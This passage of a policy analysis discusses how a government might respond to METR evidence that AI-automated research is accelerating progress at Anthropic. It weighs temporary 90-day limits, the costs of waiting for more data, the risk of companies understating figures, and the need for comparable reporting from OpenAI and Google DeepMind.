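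A government would not know which of the three columns it was in, but several measures are sensible in all of them. The burden of collecting figures, sending assessors and starting work on defences is small compared with the harm of acting three months too late. Better defences against cyberattacks would be useful even if AI progress slowed down.

The uncertainty does affect whether to impose a limit. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 3, and that a limit would do no good at 1.3 or 2. The limit would then be worth imposing only if the harm it prevented at 3 was more than five times the harm it caused. Nobody can estimate either amount well, so people who agree about METR's evidence could still reasonably disagree about the limit.

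Waiting for one more quarterly report would help, but if progress is running at three times the old rate, those three months would bring nine months of progress at that old rate, compared with about four if it is running at 1.3 times. Waiting therefore does the most harm when a limit is warranted. One compromise would be a limit that begins when the evidence first looks serious and ends after 90 days unless new figures support it. Companies would lose at most a quarter to a false alarm and would have good reason to deliver the figures on time. They would also have a reason to make the figures look low, so assessors would have to check the underlying records.

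The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. If Anthropic were moving twice as fast mainly because it had hired more researchers, limiting automated research would barely slow it. METR was far from certain that AI was the main cause. Figures on use are most valuable to a government here, because they would help it judge whether the automated research it proposed to limit was producing the speed-up.

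A limit on Anthropic alone could also let OpenAI or Google DeepMind take the lead, if either is moving just as fast. Nobody has published comparable evidence about those two companies, so a government should find out how fast they are moving before it restricts anyone. It would know sooner if all three companies were already reporting the same figures.
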